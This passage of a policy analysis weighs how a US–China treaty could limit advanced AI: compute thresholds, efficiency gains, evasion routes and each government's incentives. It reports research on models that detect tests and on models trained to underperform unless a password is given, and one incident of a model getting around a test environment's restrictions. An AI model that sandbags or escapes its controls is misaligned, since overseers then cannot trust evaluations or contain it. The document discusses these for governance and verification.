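The draft also has rules for chips, because a ceiling on operations could not be enforced if nobody knew where the computing was happening. Within 120 days, owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues calculate that they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small undeclared cluster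 could do modest training but could break the ban only very slowly. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories and track every transfer of AI chips.

Two institutions would run the agreement. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training, test models and keep the list of approved techniques. It could pause a training run that showed worrying capabilities.

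Giving both powers a veto would reassure them, but it would also mean, oddly, that a professor in Ohio would need a Chinese inspector's approval to run a small cluster for ten days, and a professor in Shanghai would need an American's. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Their draft is still useful, even to people who would never sign it, because it shows how much a ban would have to cover.

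### How to calculate training compute

Two numbers give a good estimate of a model's training compute: how many parameters it has (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) and how many tokens, or fragments of text, it trains on. The usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the errors takes about four more. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations.

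The two countries could still disagree about how to apply this formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the figure Scher and colleagues use. With all 671 billion, it gives about 18 times as much. The lower figure is correct because unused parameters add no computation, but a treaty would have to specify that only the parameters used for each token count.

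To convert operations into time, divide by the speed of the chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is more realistic. For a run of 10²⁶ operations:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
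- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 30,000 chips ≈ 96 days

The same 30,000 chips would pass MIRI's 10²⁴ ceiling in about 23 hours. Monthly inspections would come much too late, so a low ceiling needs continuous monitoring.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, such as better data or a better network design. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers often multiply a model's training compute by this gain in efficiency to get its "effective compute". If efficiency tripled every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a third of that next year and a ninth, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, the year after. A developer could then build a model with that ability while staying well below a 10²⁶ threshold meant to prevent it.

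Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain, which has decent support. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the falling price of running open-weight models and removed the part due to cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 review, reports that the result was about threefold a year, close to an earlier estimate by Epoch AI and to Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold. But other methods give very different answers. The table shows what each rate would mean for an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations, if progress were steady.

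| Yearly gain | Source | Needed after two years | Time on 30,000 chips | Time until it fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli, pooled estimate | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 15 days | 5 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 days | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 days | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high estimate | 2.8 × 10²² | 39 minutes | 1.1 years |

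The most recent estimate is the lowest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four earlier estimates in October and got a central figure of 2.5-fold, with a range of roughly 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. It mainly concerns the efficiency of running models, whereas a threshold depends on the efficiency of training them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures training directly and finds about sixfold a year, or ninefold for the models with the best methods. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how much less compute later developers need to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Its 60-fold figure is an average that uses subjective weights, and the median is 16-fold. Some of that gain comes from copying, because latecomers can learn from a stronger model's answers, but it would matter to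 a treaty just as much as gains from new methods.

Three to six is therefore a reasonable planning range for training, but progress may not be steady. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that switching from an older network design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, accounted for 72% of the efficiency gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale). The gains were far larger in big training runs than in small ones. Even a sensible schedule for lowering the threshold could prove too slow after a single discovery.

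The two governments would still need a schedule for lowering the threshold. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower it in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. If the threshold instead fell automatically every year unless both agreed to skip the cut, neither could stop it alone. But a threshold that keeps falling would eventually cover university labs and then home computers. This is why Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient training, a step they admit is normally a bad idea.

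### What a limit on training misses

Several laws and proposals already use compute thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft, made a cap its main provision. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and a US order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until Trump revoked it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither rule attaches any duty to the computing a model uses after training.

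Reinforcement learning makes it unclear which computation counts as training. Attempting a task takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from the attempt takes about six more. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters makes attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Under MIRI's limit of 10²³ operations for further training, the model could make and learn from about 12 million attempts. If its developer persuaded the inspectors that making attempts is not training, the model could make any number of attempts and learn from the best 16 million.

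Extra reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable for little additional computing. DeepSeek-R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained this way. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in all, compared with 3 × 10²⁴ for V3. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored about twice as high as V3 on a mathematics competition.

A developer can also use computing power when somebody runs the model, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem hundreds of times and keep the best answer. Ansari illustrates this with an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training if the model answers in one go but only 10²⁴ if it can work at length. The scope for this is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

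A training threshold is easier to evade with models that are never released. A company could train one model just below the threshold, have it write training material for a second, and use the second to improve a third. Each run would be legal, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice the chain without a product on sale. A treaty could count the whole chain as one run, but inspectors would then need to know where all the training data came from.

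Ansari concludes that training thresholds are useful as a first filter but inadequate alone. Ansari also rates 20 ways to govern AI while it is running, and companies already use the technology behind 15 of them. But these methods work best when whoever runs the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, which is the situation a US–China agreement would have to deal with.

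### Limits on automated AI research

Some researchers would rather limit the use of AI to improve AI, the process that could lead to superintelligence most quickly. Tadepalli models what it would take for progress to keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. AI would have to take over research tasks fast enough that people did not hold up the rest, and each chip would have to do more and more research. Tadepalli thinks the first condition probably holds. The second could go either way, because each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress would slow if that figure were below 2. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, but it is a good reason to doubt that freezing the number of chips would be enough.

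A limit on automation would need an agreed unit of measurement, and Tadepalli finds none. Each company reports different statistics. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only totals. Negotiators could instead cap the computing power that a company gives to AI agents doing research. But this use would be hard to distinguish from others, because an agent that improves a training method and one that repairs a payroll program both write code, often on the same chips.

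MIRI's draft would ban certain research topics and have officials interview the people who could work on them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so the interviews are more practical than they sound. But the plan is less adequate now than in 2025, when they wrote it. Models then did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, and they warned that controls on training would no longer be enough once models could substantially automate AI development. AI now does a growing share of that work, and officials could not extend the interviews to every copy of a model.

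### Red lines and models that recognise tests

Red lines would directly limit dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out a major cyberattack unaided. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer this approach, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The parties would have to test models after training and trust the tests. If American scientists wrote the tests, Beijing might suspect them of looking for secrets or rigging the pass mark. If each country tested its own models, the other would have to trust the results without proof.

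Models can also detect tests, because test questions often look artificial and training data contains many descriptions of tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes it look safer. It may also perform below its ability, in which case it could cross a red line on capabilities without anyone noticing.

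A developer or a government could deliberately make a model do badly on tests. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the question included a password. Testers can sometimes recover a hidden ability by training the model a little on similar tasks, but they need deep access to the model, which neither country wants to give a rival's experts.

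Test results are therefore much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a bank's network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it detected the test. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be incapable or may be holding back.

This favours a conditional pause, in which both governments agree beforehand to stop certain training if a model passes a specified test. For example, they might halt all runs above 10²⁵ operations for six months once any model completed a serious AI research project without help. The pause would restrict nothing until then, so people who doubt the danger could accept it more easily than a ban. The Superintelligence Statement would instead forbid developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe.

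By the time a model passes the test, though, a developer has already built it, and others could steal or copy it. The trigger would therefore have to be well below the point of danger, like the early-warning thresholds that the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice. A developer whose model passed would also have a strong incentive to rerun the test before telling anyone.

### Limits on use or release

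Governments accept limits on use most easily because they can keep the technology. Two examples are the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions and the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, observes that nuclear arsenals, unlike most AI, belong to a few states, stay in known places and are under a chain of command. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. Rules like these may prevent a disaster, but they leave developers free to build a superintelligence.

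A ban on publishing the weights of very capable models would be easy to check, since publication is public. It could keep dangerous tools from criminals, and it would affect models that many developers use. Yang reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, Chinese models grew from a small share of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. But Chinese companies publish their weights more often than American ones, so most of the burden would fall on China. A company could also comply with the ban by keeping its strongest model secret.

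### Whether a stand-in is good enough

Some critics conclude that no limit would work, because superintelligence has no testable definition and what negotiators can measure may not track the danger. Ansari cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argues that the relation between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. On this view, a compute threshold would burden harmless projects and miss dangerous ones.

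Arms-control treaties have often limited a measurable stand-in for something harder to define or measure. Nobody could define sea power precisely in 1922, so the Washington Naval Treaty limited the tonnage of warships, and the leading navies scrapped dozens of them. To slow the development of large warheads, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 not to test any above 150 kilotons underground. The limit was somewhat arbitrary, but seismologists could estimate a test's yield. Scher and colleagues cite both treaties as precedents and call computing an available proxy for AI capability.

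These precedents also show how states respond to limits on a stand-in. The naval treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies raced to build cruisers of the maximum size. In 1972 the two superpowers froze the number of their missile launchers, then put more warheads on each missile. A cap on training compute would similarly push developers towards more efficient methods, more reinforcement learning and more computing when models are used. Developers are already moving in these directions without a cap.

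Hooker's objection is strong against a fixed threshold used as the only test. It is weaker against a threshold that falls every year and only selects projects for closer review, because a harmless project above the threshold would be delayed rather than banned. MIRI's plan for reaching its treaty includes such a step, in which each country tells the other about major training runs before they start. Even that modest rule would require experts from both sides to agree on what counts as one training run, whether attempts in reinforcement learning count toward the total, and how fast the threshold should fall.

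## What China's leadership would accept

Chinese experts could help settle those definitions, but only China's leaders can accept a limit. Some Western researchers think Beijing has a stronger reason than any elected government to want a limit, because the Communist Party tolerates no rival power and a superintelligence might become one. If they are right, an agreement should be much easier to reach than it looks.

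### The argument from regime control

The clearest advocate of this view is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute. He usually writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, and he expects developers to build it before they know how to control it. Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), a copy of a CNBC report, quotes him as saying that even if the United States did not exist, Chinese leaders would have an incentive not to build AGI "because they want to be in control".

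In *The Hopium Wars*, an essay from the same year, Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes. He thinks each government could act before any treaty by requiring developers to show, in numbers, that they could control AGI, much as regulators already require failure rates for jet engines and nuclear reactors. No developer can do that yet, so the standard would work as a ban. The two countries would then share an interest in pressing everyone else to adopt it.

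This reasoning applies to Washington as much as to Beijing. A claim specific to China needs the further premise that a party intending to rule permanently has more to lose from a rival than politicians who expect to leave office. The idea appeared in the South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* when most experts still thought superintelligence was decades away. The article notes that Chinese censors ban supernatural stories because they suggest there are forces nobody can control.

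The party has accepted serious economic damage to weaken a rival before. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Jack Ma's finance company, Ant Group, and forced it to restructure. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) links this to a wider crackdown and a collapse in the number of new companies. But officials could summon Ma, and in February 2025, with the economy weak, Xi invited him to a meeting of business leaders. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes similar swings in AI policy, with light regulation from 2017, a crackdown from 2020 to late 2022, and then looser control to help growth.

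Elon Musk has put the argument to Chinese leaders in person. In July 2023 he said he had warned them that a "digital superintelligence" could take over the country, and that he felt the point "did resonate", according to Tangermann's *Wake Up Sheeple*. Tegmark adds that China produced its first AI regulations less than a month later. The dates don't support this. The draft of those rules came out in April 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, and Musk didn't visit until the end of May.

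For the argument to lead to a limit, China's leaders would have to believe that:

1. a system powerful enough to displace them is possible
2. they could not keep it under control
3. a joint limit would protect them better than building the system first.

A leader who accepts the first point but not the second has every reason to race.

### How much authority Chinese texts carry

Outsiders often quote any Chinese text as "China's position", although the authority behind these texts varies enormously.

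| Kind of text | Example | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | July 2024 resolution, with a clause on supervising AI safety | Sets policy for party and state |
| Xi's published remarks | Politburo study session, April 2025; Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Officials must follow them, but they are usually too general to enforce |
| National law | No comprehensive AI law yet | Binding and enforceable |
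| Ministry rules | Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding within a narrow scope |
| Guidelines and technical frameworks | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | Mostly advisory; regulators can turn them into rules |
| Article in a party journal | *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Shows what the party press may print |
| Official's remarks to the press | Planning agency, November 2026 | Statement of intent |
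| Scholar's essay or interview | Zeng Yi on superintelligence, February 2026 | The scholar's own view |

In April 2025, Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, to build systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable. At these sessions, an expert lectures the members and state media publish Xi's remarks. His instruction is about as authoritative as a Chinese statement on AI gets, but it does not specify what companies may not build.

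A law could supply the missing detail. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, but would get transition periods and "sandboxes" in which they can experiment under looser supervision. The agency had already promised in July to speed up an AI law, according to IT之家, a technology news site. The State Council, China's cabinet, included such a law in its work plans for 2023 and 2024, but used vaguer wording in the 2025 plan. The day after Wang spoke, Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, noted that China still had no unified AI law.

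### Whether the leaders believe such systems are possible

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the best evidence that Chinese officials take loss of control seriously. The national cybersecurity standards committee wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The language has become stronger with each version. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the committee could not rule out in the first version, from September 2024, that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In the second, a year later, it added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first. In the third, from September 2026, it warned that AI may show a self-accelerating trend (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*,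 2026).

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, a similar warning appeared in *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), is signed Qing Yuan, apparently a pen name. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi*'s website reprinted the passage on 27 November, so the wording was probably deliberate.

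The warning is one sentence in an essay several thousand characters long, placed after autonomous weapons and before the gap between rich and poor countries. According to jacquesthibs, some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" as a looser "burst" of intelligence. *Qiushi* regularly publishes Xi's articles, which rank far above a signed essay.

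Other party journals have published quite different views. In June 2026 *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, ran an essay in which Yang Jianlei called AI a production tool with no consciousness or values of its own and treated panic about machines replacing humans as a misunderstanding. In August Tang Shiqi, who heads Peking University's School of International Studies, asked in *Qunzhong*, a provincial party journal, whether people could stay in charge of something cleverer than themselves, and did not claim to know. The party evidently has no line on this that its writers must follow.

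In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Sheehan says that Americans ask of each new result whether AGI is close, while China's leaders mostly see AI as a way to improve many other industries. They have not spent years working towards the conclusion that AGI is close, as American safety researchers have. Chinese companies are more ambitious than the leadership. DeepSeek's founder wants to build AGI, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". But jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies take human-level AI seriously without expecting anything far beyond it. Zilan Qian, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI developing slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. A government that shared this view would see less need for a limit now.

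Chinese officials regard loss of control as possible, but there is much less evidence that China's leaders expect superintelligence. Xi's public warnings are about AI in general.

### Whether they expect control to fail

Xi has said repeatedly, most recently in Shenzhen, that AI must always remain under human control. China's practical measures fit better with reading this as an instruction to engineers, from someone who expects control to succeed, than as a reason to stop development because control will fail.

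In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers must get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, while users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a similar approach in the new framework, which combines a company's own tests with outside checks and inspections by regulators. In the article, an official from the regulator's technical centre admits that routine testing of models' guardrails still has gaps. These measures are sensible, but they depend on the system stopping when somebody blocks it, which people could not rely on with a superintelligence.

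Chinese officials also compare AI to a horse that people should ride and keep under control. In a 2023 statement collected by MIRI, China's UN ambassador warned of "a runaway wild horse" and wanted people to keep a stop button. The *Qiushi* essay ends with an appeal to ride AI well, like the legendary horse that covers a thousand li in a day.

Some prominent Chinese scientists are more pessimistic. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who helps lead China's AI safety association, says there is no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) is a conversation between Zeng and a commentator from *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, published under the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". Its appearance in state media means that the view is permissible, but the government has not adopted it as policy.

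Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, raised a different concern in an essay on 13 September 2026, warning that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He fears what hostile people could do with AI they control, and that fear gives China a reason to build stronger models of its own.

A serious accident with a Chinese model might persuade more Chinese leaders than any written argument. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a British test environment, but Beijing does not seem to have shown much alarm in public.

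### Controlling what a model says

People who argue that Beijing would restrain superintelligence often cite China's strict chatbot rules first. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that Beijing fears chatbots could lead people to question the party, and describes rules to prevent this. Since 2023, public chatbots and their underlying models have had to pass an official review, which MERICS calls a licensing regime in all but name. Xi treats online speech as a political matter, and complained to a Politburo study session that "Internet chaos pollutes social morals" (Grey, 2025, *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems*).

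A chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen massacre may still be able to copy itself to another server. Censors can check what a model says by asking it questions, but to find out whether it would resist shutdown or hide a copy of itself, testers have to give it tools and time in a secure environment and watch what it does. Preventing such behaviour requires limiting the model's access, monitoring it and having a reliable way to switch it off.

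The technical standard that China introduced for its chatbot reviews in 2024 required a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. It also told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as AI that deceives people or copies itself, but set no test for them. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not cover a far more dangerous model that a developer trained and used internally. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says that California's law requires companies to plan for AI that exceeds human control, while China's rules concentrate on information and data.

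The censorship system could still make a limit easier to enforce. Officials already know the developers, review their models and can withhold permission to release them. The leadership could probably stop a training run more quickly than an American president could, though the system is not evidence that it wants to.

### Whether a joint limit looks safer than winning

On 14 September 2026, the standards committee published the new framework, with its warning about self-accelerating AI. The same day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American debate about AI risk "fear-mongering" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). American AI executives had just asked the two countries to slow down together, and many people in China saw this as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International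 that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies and called AI a "core sovereignty capability" (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

Rejecting that pause does not mean rejecting every possible limit. How much a limit would cost China depends on what it covers:

| China's interest | Cost of a ban on superintelligence alone | Cost of a low cap on training compute |
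|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and censorship | Small, since existing AI does the job | Small at first |
| Growth through wide use of AI | Small for many years | Considerable |
| Catching up with the United States | Large if China expects to overtake | Depends on the level of the cap |
| Influence through open-weight models | Small | Large, since new models could not improve much |
| Military strength | Large if superintelligence would decide a war | Moderate |

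Surveillance gives China's leadership a strong reason to keep AI but little reason to build superintelligence. In *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026), the Human Rights Foundation, an American campaign group, warns that AI increasingly strengthens the party's control of information. The systems used for this already exist. A limit on superintelligence that left them alone would suit the party very well, which human rights campaigners would see as a serious objection to the bargain.

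Economic growth through AI does not necessarily require superintelligence either. Besides promising legislation at the press conference, Wang spoke about using AI in mining, work at heights and disaster relief, and about new test centres for manufacturing, energy and medicine, according to the business magazine Caijing. In 2025 the State Council set a target of more than 90% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Tegmark argues that "tool AI", which people can control, would bring most of the benefits.

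Beijing's fear that a limit would freeze an American lead is harder to answer, but a limit need not do that. An immediate halt to all frontier work in both countries would preserve the American advantage, whereas a ceiling somewhat above the best American models would help China, because its developers could keep improving until they reached it. Beijing would also ask about American chip export controls, which slow Chinese developers' progress toward any ceiling.

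Open-weight models have given China influence that it did not have three years ago. 凤凰网 cites research by MIT and Hugging Face in which Chinese models had 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American models. Developers have built more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. The commentator Zhou Li says the combination of published weights and low prices has challenged the closed American companies. Some Chinese engineers also see openness as a moral cause. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI to everyone. Liu regrets the race but feels unable to leave it, because other companies would carry on.

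The military incentive to build superintelligence depends on what it could do. American officials have argued that whoever builds it first could disable the other side's nuclear weapons. Sheehan told Thompson that nuclear experts have trouble believing this. If China's generals share those doubts, they have less reason to race, but also less reason to give anything up to stop the Americans. "Intelligentised" warfare has been an official aim of China's armed forces since at least 2019. The *Qiushi* essay discusses the danger that an algorithm's misjudgement could escalate a conflict.

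The last of the three beliefs has the least evidence. China's top leaders have not said in any published text that a joint limit on superintelligence would make the party safer. The *Qiushi* author instead proposes that countries start with "low-sensitivity" cooperation on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and leave room for industry to experiment.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that people had also predicted the party would hold back the internet to protect itself, and had been wrong. The party censored the internet and then used it to strengthen its rule. Schaefer expects the party to try to dominate AGI in the same way, while limiting what the technology may do at home. But the internet had no goals, so the party could learn to manage it by trial and error. If Tegmark is right about superintelligence, the party would not get a second try.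 This disagreement is about how AI will behave, which knowledge of Chinese politics can't settle.

### An organisation for sharing AI

China has already built part of the international order it would like. The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, began in July 2026, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed it. Roytburg counts 29 founding countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The organization appeals mainly to developing countries by offering them a share in AI that a few American companies might otherwise dominate. The *Qiushi* essay cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital.

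Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". That is a difficult starting point for a treaty meant to deny everyone a technology. The *Qiushi* article also calls for each state to choose its own way of regulating AI, and objects to small groups of countries working outside the UN. MIRI's draft treaty, under which an American and a Chinese official would jointly approve other people's research, would conflict with most of these principles.

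Beijing is not rigid about them, though. In September the foreign ministry called the UN the main channel for governing AI and in the same answer welcomed the dialogue with Washington (Xinhua). The planning agency's Wang has called for shared safety standards and joint work on risk warnings, within a multilateral framework (Sina Finance). Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for a promise of help with peaceful nuclear power. A similar exchange of useful AI for a promise not to build superintelligence would fit the new organisation's purpose better than a plain ban. But China would have to bind itself too, and nothing its officials have said about the organisation suggests that it will restrict what Chinese developers can train.

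### Whether one-party states keep agreements

China's leadership might not keep to a limit even if it wanted one. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* examines how a treaty proposed by the campaign group ControlAI would work in China. It concludes that the treaty would probably run into difficulty because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work.

Political scientists have long argued about whether democracies are better at keeping promises. The usual theory is that they are, because voters punish leaders who break them. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Brett Ashley Leeds, 2003) found that democracies were less likely to violate their alliances. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch, 2004) found the opposite, and suggested that changes of government make democratic policy less stable. *Autocratic Audience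 Costs* (Jessica Weeks, 2008) found that threats by one-party states were about as credible as those by democracies, because senior party figures could punish a leader who backed down, while threats by personal dictatorships were less credible. None of these studies examined arms-control treaties, so the findings apply only loosely.

Weeks's distinction matters for China, which has moved towards personal rule. Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and has filled the top ranks with loyalists. He can make a decision quickly and impose it on the ministries, the army and the companies. He can also reverse it quickly, as in December 2022, when China dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks. Nobody in the party is well placed to object, and few outside it can. HRF points out that China has silenced the journalists, lawyers and labour advocates who might challenge harmful uses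 of AI. They are also the people most likely to expose a secret training project.

Secrecy is dangerous even when the leaders are sincere, because officials who fear punishment hide bad news. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests while millions starved. In early 2020 the authorities in Wuhan played down the first cases of Covid-19. A provincial government proud of its local AI company might similarly say nothing about a model that had escaped, so Beijing could break an agreement without knowing it.

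Under the Montreal Protocol, China agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, by 2010. In 2018 scientists noticed that worldwide emissions were rising, and measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced between 40% and 60% of the increase to eastern China, where factories were illegally using the gas to make insulating foam. Once foreign monitoring had exposed the cheating, China's central government first played down its scale, then inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. However, the foam makers were small businesses, which Beijing could sacrifice far more easily than DeepSeek or the army.

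China's record on larger commitments is mixed. It has announced no nuclear test since 1996, though it never ratified the test ban. But in 2017 a foreign ministry spokesperson said that the 1984 treaty with Britain on Hong Kong no longer had any practical meaning, 30 years before its guarantees were due to expire. Democracies also abandon agreements. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and, after a change of president, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. American governments usually leave agreements publicly, however. The main danger with China is a breach that nobody reports, which is a reason to require strong verification rather than to refuse to negotiate.

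### Signs of a real wish for limits

More speeches about human control would say little about what Beijing is willing to give up, and so would stricter chatbot rules. Better evidence would be steps that cost the government or its companies something:

- Regulators stop a Chinese company from automating its own research, even though it has broken no censorship rule. Zhipu's plan for a "fully self-training" model could be an early test.
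- A mandatory Chinese standard sets a number, such as an amount of training compute or a test score, at which a developer must stop.
- The government reports a dangerous failure of a Chinese model before foreign researchers discover it.
- China sends people who test frontier models to the dialogue with Washington, and lets them discuss what they have found.
- Chinese diplomats propose a text, at the UN or in the new organisation, that would restrict China's own developers.

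Any one of these could have another explanation. For example, regulators might stop a company because its founder had offended someone powerful. The planned AI law may be the first real test, because its drafters will have to decide whether to keep the exemption for models that companies never offer to the public.

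## What the United States would accept, and when racing pays

The United States is ahead in AI, so a limit would reduce its lead, while China would give up a chance to catch up. Washington has rejected global regulation and has not offered to slow down. Even so, the president's statements are more compatible with a deal with Xi than with one at the United Nations.

### "Robust" or "globalist"

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said the country was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. Two days later, before his summit with Xi, he posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), Roytburg reports. The threat of prosecution may deter a careless company, but prosecutors usually act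 after the harm is done, which is too late if nobody can stop the system.

Trump's tone softened in November. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management.

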